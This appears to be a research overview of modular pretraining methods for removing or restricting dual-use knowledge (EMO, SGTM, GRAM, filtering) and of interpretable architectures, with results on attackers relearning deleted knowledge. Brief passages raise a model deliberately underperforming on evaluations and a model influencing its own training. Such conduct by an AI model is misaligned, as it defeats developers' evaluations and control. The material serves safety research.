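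A smaller fixed pool would probably confine each subject better, but the trial with a fixed size of 32 suggests it would also weaken the full model. The flexibility that makes EMO useful as a general model may therefore make its knowledge harder to remove. Pools are also too broad to isolate most hazardous subjects. A paper on dangerous viruses will probably use much the same experts as one on vaccines, because the rule does not account for danger and the router tends to group similar documents.

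Deletion tests on ordinary models have had discouraging results. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed each token's most heavily weighted experts from OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the tested layers from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. (Nats are the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.083 nats raises perplexity by about 9%.) In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats. Other parts of the network can apparently make up for most missing experts, so an expert can be very active on a subject without being necessary for it.

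In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whole groups of experts in Command A+, an open-weight model with 218 billion parameters. They chose 16 of the 128 experts for each of six areas: mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They fixed these choices before the experiment, then switched off one group at a time. A group counted as a module if switching it off harmed its own area more than switching off 16 random experts did, and harmed each related area at most a third as much as its own.

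Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Without it, the loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about six. The limit for random experts was 0.64, and the worst side effect was a rise of 0.43 on English. Spanish passed on one collection of text and failed a stricter statistical test on another. Switching off the code group raised the loss on code but did not change the share of programming problems solved, although 60 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect. The test may also understate how modular the model is, because Salomone and colleagues appear to have switched off the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although these numbers do not correspond between layers. Choosing the experts separately for each layer, as EMO's evaluation does, would be fairer.

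A similar experiment on EMO would delete the biology group, measure performance on biology and every other subject, and compare the losses with those from deleting experts used equally often but chosen without regard to subject. Jin and colleagues ran a simpler version for REX, with random experts as the control. Fine-tuning the reduced model would then show how quickly it regains its performance on biology. Comparing the results with those from the ordinary model trained on the same data would show how much of the effect comes from document pools.

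Wang and colleagues propose safety uses as future work. A service for children could switch off the experts that handle gambling or adult content, and a developer could make specialised biomedical knowledge available only to some users. They also suggest that an auditor could look for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that strongly activates the experts for creative writing. This monitoring needs only the division by subject that they have already measured. The two proposals for restricting access depend on the deletion test.

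### Who saves memory

EMO can save memory, which gives developers a reason to adopt it even if they have no interest in safety. A 32-expert group needs only about 4 billion of EMO's 14 billion parameters, so a company that wants to run a coding assistant on a laptop could load only that group. Safety researchers would also benefit if the same groups turned out to be removable.

This reasoning is weaker for a provider that serves every subject at once. It receives questions about law, code and medicine in the same second, so it has to keep all the experts in memory somewhere. EMO runs as many experts per token as the ordinary model, so it doesn't reduce computation either. The developers of the largest models are mostly in this position, and their models are the most likely to contain dangerous knowledge.

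Providers could still gain something by sorting requests. When a processor generates text for many users together, it has to read the parameters of every expert that any of them needs at that step. *ELDR* sends requests that use similar experts to the same machines. With 32 to 128 requests in a batch, batches from one domain activated 17% to 21% fewer experts per step than mixed batches, and batches in a single language activated 3% to 10% fewer. These figures come from ordinary models, so a provider can get this reduction without changing how it pretrains. EMO's sharper groups might increase the reduction, but nobody has measured that. Sorting also makes the load more uneven when demand for one subject suddenly rises.

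EMO also has to compete with compression methods that work on finished models. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons from ordinary MoE models, which reduced memory use by 36% to 43% and made prompt processing 17% to 39% faster, while aiming to preserve the models' abilities in every subject. EMO can save much more memory, but only for a user who can give up most subjects.

Even a developer who adopted EMO to save memory would have no commercial reason to make its groups removable. A customer who loads the coding group wants it to write good code and does not care whether the other experts can also write code. If spreading knowledge over more experts improved the full model, the developer would have good reason to allow it. The erosion argument therefore applies to EMO in part, because pressure to save memory would preserve groups that work alone but would not keep their knowledge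 out of the other experts.

### Later training and uptake

Developers would also need the groups to survive post-training. Some evidence from ordinary MoE models is encouraging. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by their importance to each subject at successive points in training. The rankings kept changing during pretraining, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints, but hardly changed in post-training, where the correlations were above 0.99. If EMO behaves the same way, a chat model built from it should keep most of its groups, though reinforcement learning on a narrow task could still disrupt them.

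In a first attempt at training one group separately, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-expert group and put it back in place of the original experts. The full model improved, but less than the group did alone. A developer could eventually use this approach to update a restricted capability without retraining the rest of the model.

Ai2 has released EMO as well as the ordinary model trained alongside it, the version with late pools, and the training code. In a July 2026 account of its modular projects, Ai2 presents EMO as the pretraining part of a programme that also includes FlexOlmo and BAR. No other developer is known to have trained a model with document pools, and EMO is far smaller than the models that providers serve to the public. The missing deletion test needs no new pretraining, so anyone with enough computing power to run a 14-billion-parameter model could carry it out on the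 released versions.

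## SGTM and GRAM: removable modules built in from the start

EMO's experts form their own groups, and its training rule doesn't stop the rest of the model from learning the same subjects. SGTM (selective gradient masking) and GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) try to prevent this by fixing before pretraining which parameters may learn from hazardous text. Neither method needs mixture-of-experts layers, and researchers have tested both only on dense models trained from scratch. Their results therefore show how well the purpose-built strategy works when the goal is removal.

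### Gradient routing

Both methods build on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then adjusts every parameter to lower the loss. Gradient routing sets some of these gradients to zero, depending on the text. For example, the whole network still helps to predict a sentence about viruses, but only a chosen part learns from it. In a talk also titled *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024), who supervised the work, contrasts this with penalising a model for unwanted knowledge, which may only teach it not to show that knowledge.

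Cloud and colleagues tried the idea on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories containing words such as "tree" or "forest", about a fifth of the data. They added neurons to a few layers, directed learning from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then repaired the damage from the deletion with a little fine-tuning on the other stories. According to Turner, the result was slightly worse than a model that had never trained on the tree stories, but much better than RMU.

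Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over leaving labelled text out of training, because labels always miss some unwanted text and routing can still work when they do. Once a part of the network specialises in the labelled examples, it also learns related material that nobody labelled, an effect they call absorption. In one experiment, they directed learning about the token "California" to a single dimension of the vectors that pass between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

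A forum essay, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, cites a similar result from Cloud and colleagues, who routed only 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to chosen neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 0.182 nats on virology text and 0.032 on general text, equivalent to perplexity increases of about 20% and 3%. The loss also rose on virology words outside the list, so absorption took place, but most of the virology knowledge probably stayed in the model.

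### Where to block the gradient

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the numbers that neurons output, whereas SGTM masks the gradients of parameters. To see the difference, suppose a layer has a general module and a removable module, each with one neuron and no non-linear function. The general neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, and both weights of the removable neuron are 1. Given an input of 1, the layer outputs 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Suppose also that the text is hazardous and the loss rises by one unit for each unit of output.

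| Gradient | Ordinary training | Activation gradient masked | Parameter gradients masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General module, input weight | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| General module, output weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Removable module, input weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Removable module, output weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signal to earlier layers | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Masking the general neuron's activation gradient protects its input weight but not its output weight, so some hazardous knowledge can still enter the general module. Masking also cuts the signal to earlier layers from 7 to 1, as if the general module had contributed nothing to the prediction, so the removable parts of those layers learn from a distorted signal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by calculating every gradient normally and then setting the general parameters' gradients to zero. It also does this in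 every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked only a few layers.

### SGTM

In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each transformer block, they set aside 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. These are the forget parameters, and the retain parameters are all the others. The label on a piece of text determines how the model trains on it:

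- Text labelled as biology updates only the forget parameters.
- For a small sample of text known to concern other subjects, the forget parameters are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero permanently.

Biology that the labels miss ends up in the last category, where nothing stops it from reaching the retain parameters. To measure this leakage, Shilov and colleagues used children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and deliberately leaving some of it unlabelled. They then worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the SGTM model did after deletion. In a run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, this came to 965,000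 tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. With filtering, all of the unlabelled Spanish would have counted as leakage.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish produced much larger relative updates in the forget parameters than English did, which supports the idea of absorption. But Spanish and English are far easier to tell apart than dangerous and harmless biology.

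The Wikipedia experiments compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter left out articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. Because differences in loss are hard to interpret, each loss was converted into the compute that a model trained without filtering would need to reach it. The table shows how far that compute falls short of a full training run, so a high number means the model knows little about the subject.

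| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative values for general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering was used to train on more general text. SGTM had a penalty of about 5%. Its best result is that it removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects. The choice between SGTM and the weak filter is less obvious, since SGTM removed only slightly more biology and lost far more medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues prefer SGTM because it removes more biology at any given level of retained knowledge, but that comparison includes filtered models stopped partway through training, which a developer would have no reason to release.

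To test whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps after RMU and 350 after SGTM. The model trained with the strict filter also took 350 steps, and the one trained with the weak filter took 325, so SGTM resisted relearning about as well as never training on the labelled text. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training data.

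Shilov and colleagues also checked whether SGTM relearned slowly only because it was a slightly worse model. They repeated the test with filtered models whose training was stopped early, when their general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM recovered faster than the weakly filtered model at first, and then at about the same rate. Evidently some of its biology knowledge was easy to restore, but most of it was not.

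The same training run could in principle supply a second model for trusted users, the version before deletion. But in the default setup, that version was poor at biology, with a shortfall of 85%, because a few small modules could not learn the subject well without help from the rest of the network. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the modules and let biology text also update the token vectors and the feed-forward output matrices, the shortfall before deletion dropped to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, so this setup made the full version more useful but removed biology less thoroughly.

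### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed GRAM to supply several versions of a model from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a company that carried out the research with Anthropic. Each feed-forward layer keeps a full-sized core network and gains a small extra network, or module, for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses). The layer's output is

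h_out = E_core(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h), with i running over the modules.

The switch mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Instead of a router, the label on the text sets the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core, attention and all other shared parameters learn from it only with a certain probability. On general text, the core always learns, and with another probability a randomly chosen module also runs and learns. Without this training of modules on general text, the core would do worse on such text whenever a module was on.

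Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it describes the shared weights as frozen on dual-use text. In the main experiments, they still learned from about half of the dual-use batches, so GRAM lacks FlexOlmo's exact removal guarantee. Roland and colleagues gave up some isolation to make the modules more capable, much as Shilov and colleagues did.

The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, and a ratio of 1 means it matches the finished ordinary model. In a small model trained on children's stories, letting the shared weights learn from every dual-use batch instead of none raised the ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 for retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 for deleted topics.

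The table shows the main results for that small model, with four story topics standing in for dual-use subjects. The adapter method trains a base model on general text alone and freezes it. It then trains a small low-rank addition for each topic, similar to the compressed experts in FlexMoRE. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

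| Method | General text | Retained topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, one model per version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are very close to those of filtering in every column. The ratios for deleted topics look high because all the stories share most of their language, so even a model trained without stories about aliens can predict them fairly well.

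A more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. Each category's module can be on or off, which gives 16 possible configurations. GRAM again came close to separately filtered models in both what it kept and what it lost. With the virology module on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98.

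Each category had only 40 million tokens of text, far less than a FlexOlmo expert trained on. A GRAM module can learn from so little text because the core already supplies grammar and general knowledge. DEMix has no such core, and its ratio for retained topics was only 0.18 in Roland and colleagues' test on the stories. A small module beside a shared network therefore seems much more practical than a full-sized expert for small hazardous subjects.

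### Relearning and scale

Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject by fine-tuning the 800-million-parameter model on 512 passages from it, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. They describe this as a limited attacker and expect that one with much more text could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. The attack on SGTM used up to 92 million tokens of biology, so the GRAM result is weaker evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

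Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested the version that keeps only virology. The gap between retained and deleted subjects widened with size, for filtered models as well as for GRAM. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger model also learns facts specific to a subject, which it misses if it never trains on that subject.

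Larger models also resisted relearning better, but the test was easier for them. The attacker had 512 passages at every model size, while the training data grew with the model. That works out to about 22% of the original text on a subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker trying to restore a large model's knowledge would presumably gather more text.

The result at 5 billion parameters is also less certain than the others. Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once. At the largest size, they changed how they combined gradients but not how often they sampled dual-use text, which made GRAM's virology score higher than intended. A 5-billion-parameter model is also small next to the production models described earlier, and the researchers have not tested GRAM at frontier scale.

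All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts the next token. Roland and colleagues consider this a good guide to performance on real tasks, but nobody has checked whether a GRAM model without its virology module would fail to help with a virology experiment. The GRAM experiments also did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues had to unfreeze FlexOlmo's shared layers for such training, so this training could well weaken the separation in GRAM too.

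No method of this kind solves the problem of entangled knowledge. If making a vaccine requires the same facts as making a virus more dangerous, a developer has to put those facts either in the core, where everyone can use them, or in a module that most users cannot access.

### Filtering as the cheaper rival

Filtering pretraining data is a much simpler way to remove knowledge by controlling what a model learns from. A developer runs a classifier over the training data, removes what it flags, and trains as usual. Chen, Tucker and colleagues did this at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the score expected from guessing, and the model kept its beneficial capabilities.

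Roland and colleagues say that training with GRAM takes a fifth as much compute as filtering, but they compare one GRAM run with five separately filtered models. A developer who wants only a safe public version needs one training run with either method, so GRAM saves no compute, and filtering is easier to carry out.

The forum essay gives three reasons to prefer gradient routing over filtering. First, filtering would need up to 2^N training runs to cover every combination of N categories of dangerous knowledge, or 65,536 runs for the 16 categories the essay lists, while routing needs one. Second, routing copes better with imperfect labels. Third, because the knowledge sits in a known place, researchers can turn it down partway and see how the model's behaviour changes. They might, for example, remove what a model knows about its own evaluations to see whether it has been underperforming on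 purpose. Roland and colleagues found that they could adjust a module smoothly between off and on without affecting general text, but they did not use this for monitoring.

The adapter method also needs only one full base model, which weakens the argument from combinations. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, adapters did about as well as GRAM, using tools that developers already have. GRAM did better when several subjects were enabled at once. With all four modules on, GRAM's virology score stayed the same, while the adapters interfered with one another and every score fell. Roland and colleagues cannot yet explain the difference. A developer who needed only one or two restricted subjects at a time might reasonably choose a filtered model with adapters.

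The argument from labels has better support. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general, and their ratio for deleted subjects was 0.85. With GRAM, unlabelled text trained the core and every module together, and the ratio was 0.60. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99. Absorption seems to make a large difference here, although GRAM needed smaller modules than usual to perform well.

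Real classifiers, however, miss the hazardous text that looks least like their examples, rather than a random half of it, and a module may also be least likely to absorb that text. Classifiers can catch nearly all hazardous text if the developer accepts false alarms. Shilov and colleagues cite one that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. With routing, the wrongly flagged text would still help train the version for trusted users.

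Replies to the essay make the case for filtering. One commenter thinks leading developers will choose mainly on performance, where gradient routing does worse, and knew of no test of relearning. SGTM's loss of general knowledge supports the point about performance, but its fine-tuning results show that routing can resist relearning about as well as filtering.

Another commenter predicts that gradients passing back through the designated weights will teach earlier layers the same knowledge. This is a problem if only a few layers have masks. SGTM prevents it for labelled text by masking the shared parameters in every layer, but GRAM allows it in half of the dual-use batches, and both methods allow it for unlabelled text. A third commenter worries, more speculatively, that a model able to recognise which text trains the module could influence what the rest of the network learns.

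On this evidence, filtering is the better choice for a single public model whose training data is well labeled. Routing becomes worthwhile when a developer wants to give some users access to the restricted knowledge, or expects much of the restricted data to be unlabeled.

### A new architecture or an addition

GRAM has no router and does not choose experts for each token, although the abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* on the conference's website calls it a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts". Its layer is closer to an ordinary dense layer, because adding the outputs of several simple feed-forward networks gives the same result as one wider network whose neurons fall into blocks. A GRAM model with every module on is therefore a standard transformer with wider feed-forward layers, and deleting every module returns those layers to their original width. SGTM sets aside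 existing neurons instead of adding new ones.

The form of the modules hardly matters either. When Roland and colleagues replaced them with low-rank adapters in a 100-million-parameter model and kept GRAM's training rules, the results were nearly the same. GRAM is best described as a small addition to a standard architecture, with its own training method. Existing software could run any single version with little change, but a provider serving many versions from one copy would have to set the switches for each request.

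But the developer has to make the change during pretraining, when mistakes are most expensive. The developer also needs labels for the whole training set, or at least a good sample of it. The forum essay proposes that people who write hazardous documents attach a standard marker for each category. This would make labelling cheaper, but it depends on people outside the company cooperating. GRAM also uses a separate optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) for the core and for each module.

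Details of the training code can matter a lot. Large training runs add up the gradients from many small batches before each update, and GRAM has to keep the sums for different modules separate. In a test on a model with 200 million parameters, the ratio for retained subjects was 0.75 when each update used only one kind of text. It rose to 1.11 when each update mixed several kinds and kept their gradients separate. The ordinary model also improved, from 0.76 to 1.00, so only part of the problem was specific to GRAM. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

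Shilov et al. and Roland et al. tested only dense networks, so a developer of a large MoE model would also have to work out how to adapt their methods. GRAM modules could perhaps run beside the routed experts, as shared experts do, but the developer would also need rules for which text the routers and experts may learn from. REX later applied gradient masking to finished MoE models.

GRAM has not been used in any production Claude model, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be". AE Studio reports in its newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since named the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. AE Studio stands to benefit if the method succeeds.

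## Architectures designed to be interpretable

SGTM and GRAM are designed to have removable modules, while other architectures are designed to have parts that people can understand. Some of these need much more compute. MoE-X keeps the ordinary MoE layer but changes the function inside each expert and the rule for choosing experts. Monet divides the layer into a very large number of small experts. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have no experts and set most individual weights to zero. All three are meant to reduce superposition by giving the model many neurons or connections and using few of them at once.

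### MoE-X: fewer active neurons in each expert

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tested their ideas by training small language models to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The true position of the pieces is always known, which allows a check that ordinary text does not. To compute their coverage score, they find the neuron that best detects each property of the board and average those neurons' F1 scores. Their reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the whole board.

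In dense models, widening the feed-forward layers raised coverage more efficiently than enlarging the whole model. Activating fewer neurons usually helped too, although activating the fewest was not always best.

An MoE layer works like one very wide, sparse feed-forward layer in which only the selected experts' neurons run. But inside those experts, almost every neuron is active. Yang and colleagues ran two of eight experts per token, with 2,048 neurons each, and about 4,091 of those 4,096 neurons had a non-zero output. This is because GELU, the usual smooth activation function, rarely outputs exactly zero. When they replaced it with ReLU, the number of active neurons fell to about 166.

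They also replaced the router. An ordinary router learns which experts improve the prediction, whereas the MoE-X router favours the experts that would have the fewest active neurons. Running all the experts to count their active neurons would waste the saving, so the router estimates the count. It treats each expert's weights as random draws from bell curves, which means that the inputs to the expert's neurons also follow a bell curve, with some mean m and standard deviation s. The share of neurons above zero is then

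share active ≈ Φ(m/s)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If m/s is −1 for one expert and 0 for another, the router expects 16% of the first expert's neurons to be active (about 325) and half of the second's (1,024), so it prefers the first. This adds little computation, because the router needs only averages of each expert's weights and a few dot products. An expert that never did anything would win every time, so the ordinary training on prediction has to keep the selected experts useful.

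The table gives the chess results. All the models have the same number of active parameters, and lower loss is better.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, gated GELU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary experts, new router | – | 0.404 | 0.740 |
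| ReLU experts, ordinary router | – | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet (two versions) | 0.210 and 0.212 | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |

Ordinary experts account for nearly all of the gain in coverage over the dense model. Some of that gain may come from the way the score works, since the best detector is picked from 16,384 neurons in the eight experts but only 4,096 in the dense layer. MoE-X has as many neurons as the ordinary experts and practically the same coverage. It is clearly better on reconstruction, mostly because of ReLU. The new router contributes about 0.01.

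Yang and colleagues then trained MoE-X on web text in two sizes, with 180 million and 555 million active parameters. On one collection of web pages, the smaller model had slightly worse perplexity than a model with ordinary experts (19.4 against 18.4), while the larger model had better perplexity (14.8 against 15.4). To measure readability, they had a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons were active. The smaller MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder attached to GPT-2, an older dense model from OpenAI, and the larger one did better.

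### Monet: very many small experts

Monet, presented by Park, Ahn, Kim and Kang in 2025, is based on the idea that if experts are small and numerous enough, each might hold a single concept. A developer could then remove a subject by switching off the right experts. An experiment with image classifiers supports the idea that more numerous experts are more specialized. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), researchers switched off one expert at a time and recorded which kinds of image the model could no longer classify. Switching off a perfectly monosemantic expert, meaning one that holds a single concept, would affect only one kind. The experts came steadily closer to this as their number rose from 32 to 1,024.

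An ordinary router needs one row of weights per expert, which takes a lot of memory and compute when there are hundreds of thousands of experts. Monet instead uses product keys, which identify each expert by a pair of entries, one from each of two lists. With 500 entries in each list, the router can cover 250,000 experts by calculating only 1,000 scores. In the standard form of this method, expert (i, j) has the score aᵢ + bⱼ, the sum of its two entries' scores.

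The shortcut ties the experts' scores together. For any two experts (1, 1) and (2, 2),

(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) = (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

so if a token needs those two experts and both score 4, then experts (1, 2) and (2, 1) also average 4, whether or not they are relevant. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why Monet did poorly in their chess test, where both versions were less readable than the ordinary dense model. They offer this as a hypothesis. They also scored neurons, whereas Monet's designers meant people to read whole experts, and they were testing a rival to their own design.

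Park and colleagues also tested removing domain knowledge by switching experts off. An expert can be a good unit to delete even if its neurons are hard to read, so the chess scores do not bear directly on this use. The linked scores could matter, though, because after a developer deletes expert (1, 1), other experts in the same row and column will still tend to score highly for tokens that used it. Any copy of the knowledge in those experts would remain in use.

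### Weight-sparse transformers: few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went much further from standard practice. In a dense layer, every neuron connects to every number in the token's vector. These OpenAI researchers allowed each neuron only a few connections, so that a person could trace them. Their training procedure adds one operation to an ordinary transformer:

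1. After each training step, rank the weights in every matrix by absolute size.
2. Keep the largest ones and set the rest to zero.
3. Start with all the weights allowed, and lower the allowance gradually over the first half of training.

For example, if a row is (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −1.2) and only two weights can be non-zero, the row becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −1.2). A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Most of the models had eight layers and were trained only on Python code.

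Gao and colleagues measured a model's readability by the size of its circuits. A circuit is the smallest part of the model that can do a given task when everything outside it is frozen at its average value. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and counted the connections in each task's circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss. Deleting only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

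One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They were right, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A description of when an expert is active does not support predictions like this, because it leaves out how the model uses the expert's output.

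Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, so these are favourable examples. Each analysis took about a day. Circuits for harder tasks still contained parts with several functions. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out minor components with another 1,217 connections.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied whole models instead of chosen tasks. They deleted one non-zero weight at a time, found the text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing that text. A rule passed if it covered no more than half of all positions, if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and if restoring it everywhere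 else undid at most 25%.

On new text, 15% of the sampled weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models reliably passed. In a pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% reliably passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to explain, but most of the non-zero weights in these small models have no reliable short description.

### Why scattered zeros are expensive

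Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Some of the extra computation comes from the training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and further research might improve this. But much of it comes from how processors work.

Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. These units are fast partly because they fetch each block from memory in one piece. If one in 1,000 weights in a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix is non-zero, and these are scattered at random, a block of 128 by 256 contains about 33 of them, and almost certainly no block is empty. The processor therefore has to fetch and multiply every block, even though 99.9% of the weights are zero.

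The processor could instead handle the non-zero weights one by one in its general-purpose units. On an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, the general-purpose units perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the block units. On those figures alone, the change would save time once fewer than 6% of the weights were non-zero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found it worthwhile below 1%. Nvidia's processors can also skip zeros when at least two of every four weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

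Training adds further overhead because it requires gradients for every weight, including those set to zero. These gradients are used to calculate how large the zeroed weights would become after the next update, which helps determine which weights to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce this overhead, but they do not expect scattered sparsity ever to match the efficiency of dense networks, even on purpose-built hardware, because the wiring needed to deliver individual weights takes up space on the chip.

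Skipping whole experts avoids these difficulties. The processor never fetches the experts that the router doesn't select, and because each expert is a set of complete matrices, running a selected one is an ordinary dense multiplication. This is the clearest reason why MoE layers are used in models with more than a trillion parameters, while weight-sparse transformers remain interpretable only up to tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

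For the same reason, there is a limit to how small experts can usefully be. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou et al., 2026) explains that loading an expert's weights takes much longer than using them once, so loading is efficient only if many tokens in the batch use that expert. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 384 experts would receive 64 on average. If the layer had 250,000 experts and still ran six per token, each expert would receive about one token every ten batches. Interpretability researchers want parts that respond to rare concepts, but current hardware runs such rarely used parts least efficiently.

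### Small models to study, and bridges to large ones

Gao and colleagues suggest training a series of readable weight-sparse models, up to about the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model), for researchers to study. They do not propose that companies deploy weight-sparse models, which they consider unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. The bracket trick is a small piece of evidence that large dense models use similar circuits, in which case researchers would know from the readable models what to look for in the dense ones.

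They also propose a bridge between a sparse model and an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside small translators, one before each attention and feed-forward layer, which convert activations between the two models. The training loss rewards accurate translation and good predictions from hybrids that combine the early layers of one model with the later layers of the other. A researcher can then find a readable part in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model.

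In a test with two four-layer models, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and come from very small models. Since bridging a frontier model over all its training data would cost too much, Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

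A bridge can be added to an existing dense model without changing it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also suggests two ways around the inefficiency of sparse models. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. The other is to find more efficient ways of training interpretable models, which might be easier to put into production.

### Cheaper and larger successors

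Later designs reduce this drawback by making neuron activity sparse instead of the connections between neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active on each token. A description test like the one for MoE-X, run on 100 random neurons, gave an accuracy of 87%, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well. A dense model of the same width reached 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity.

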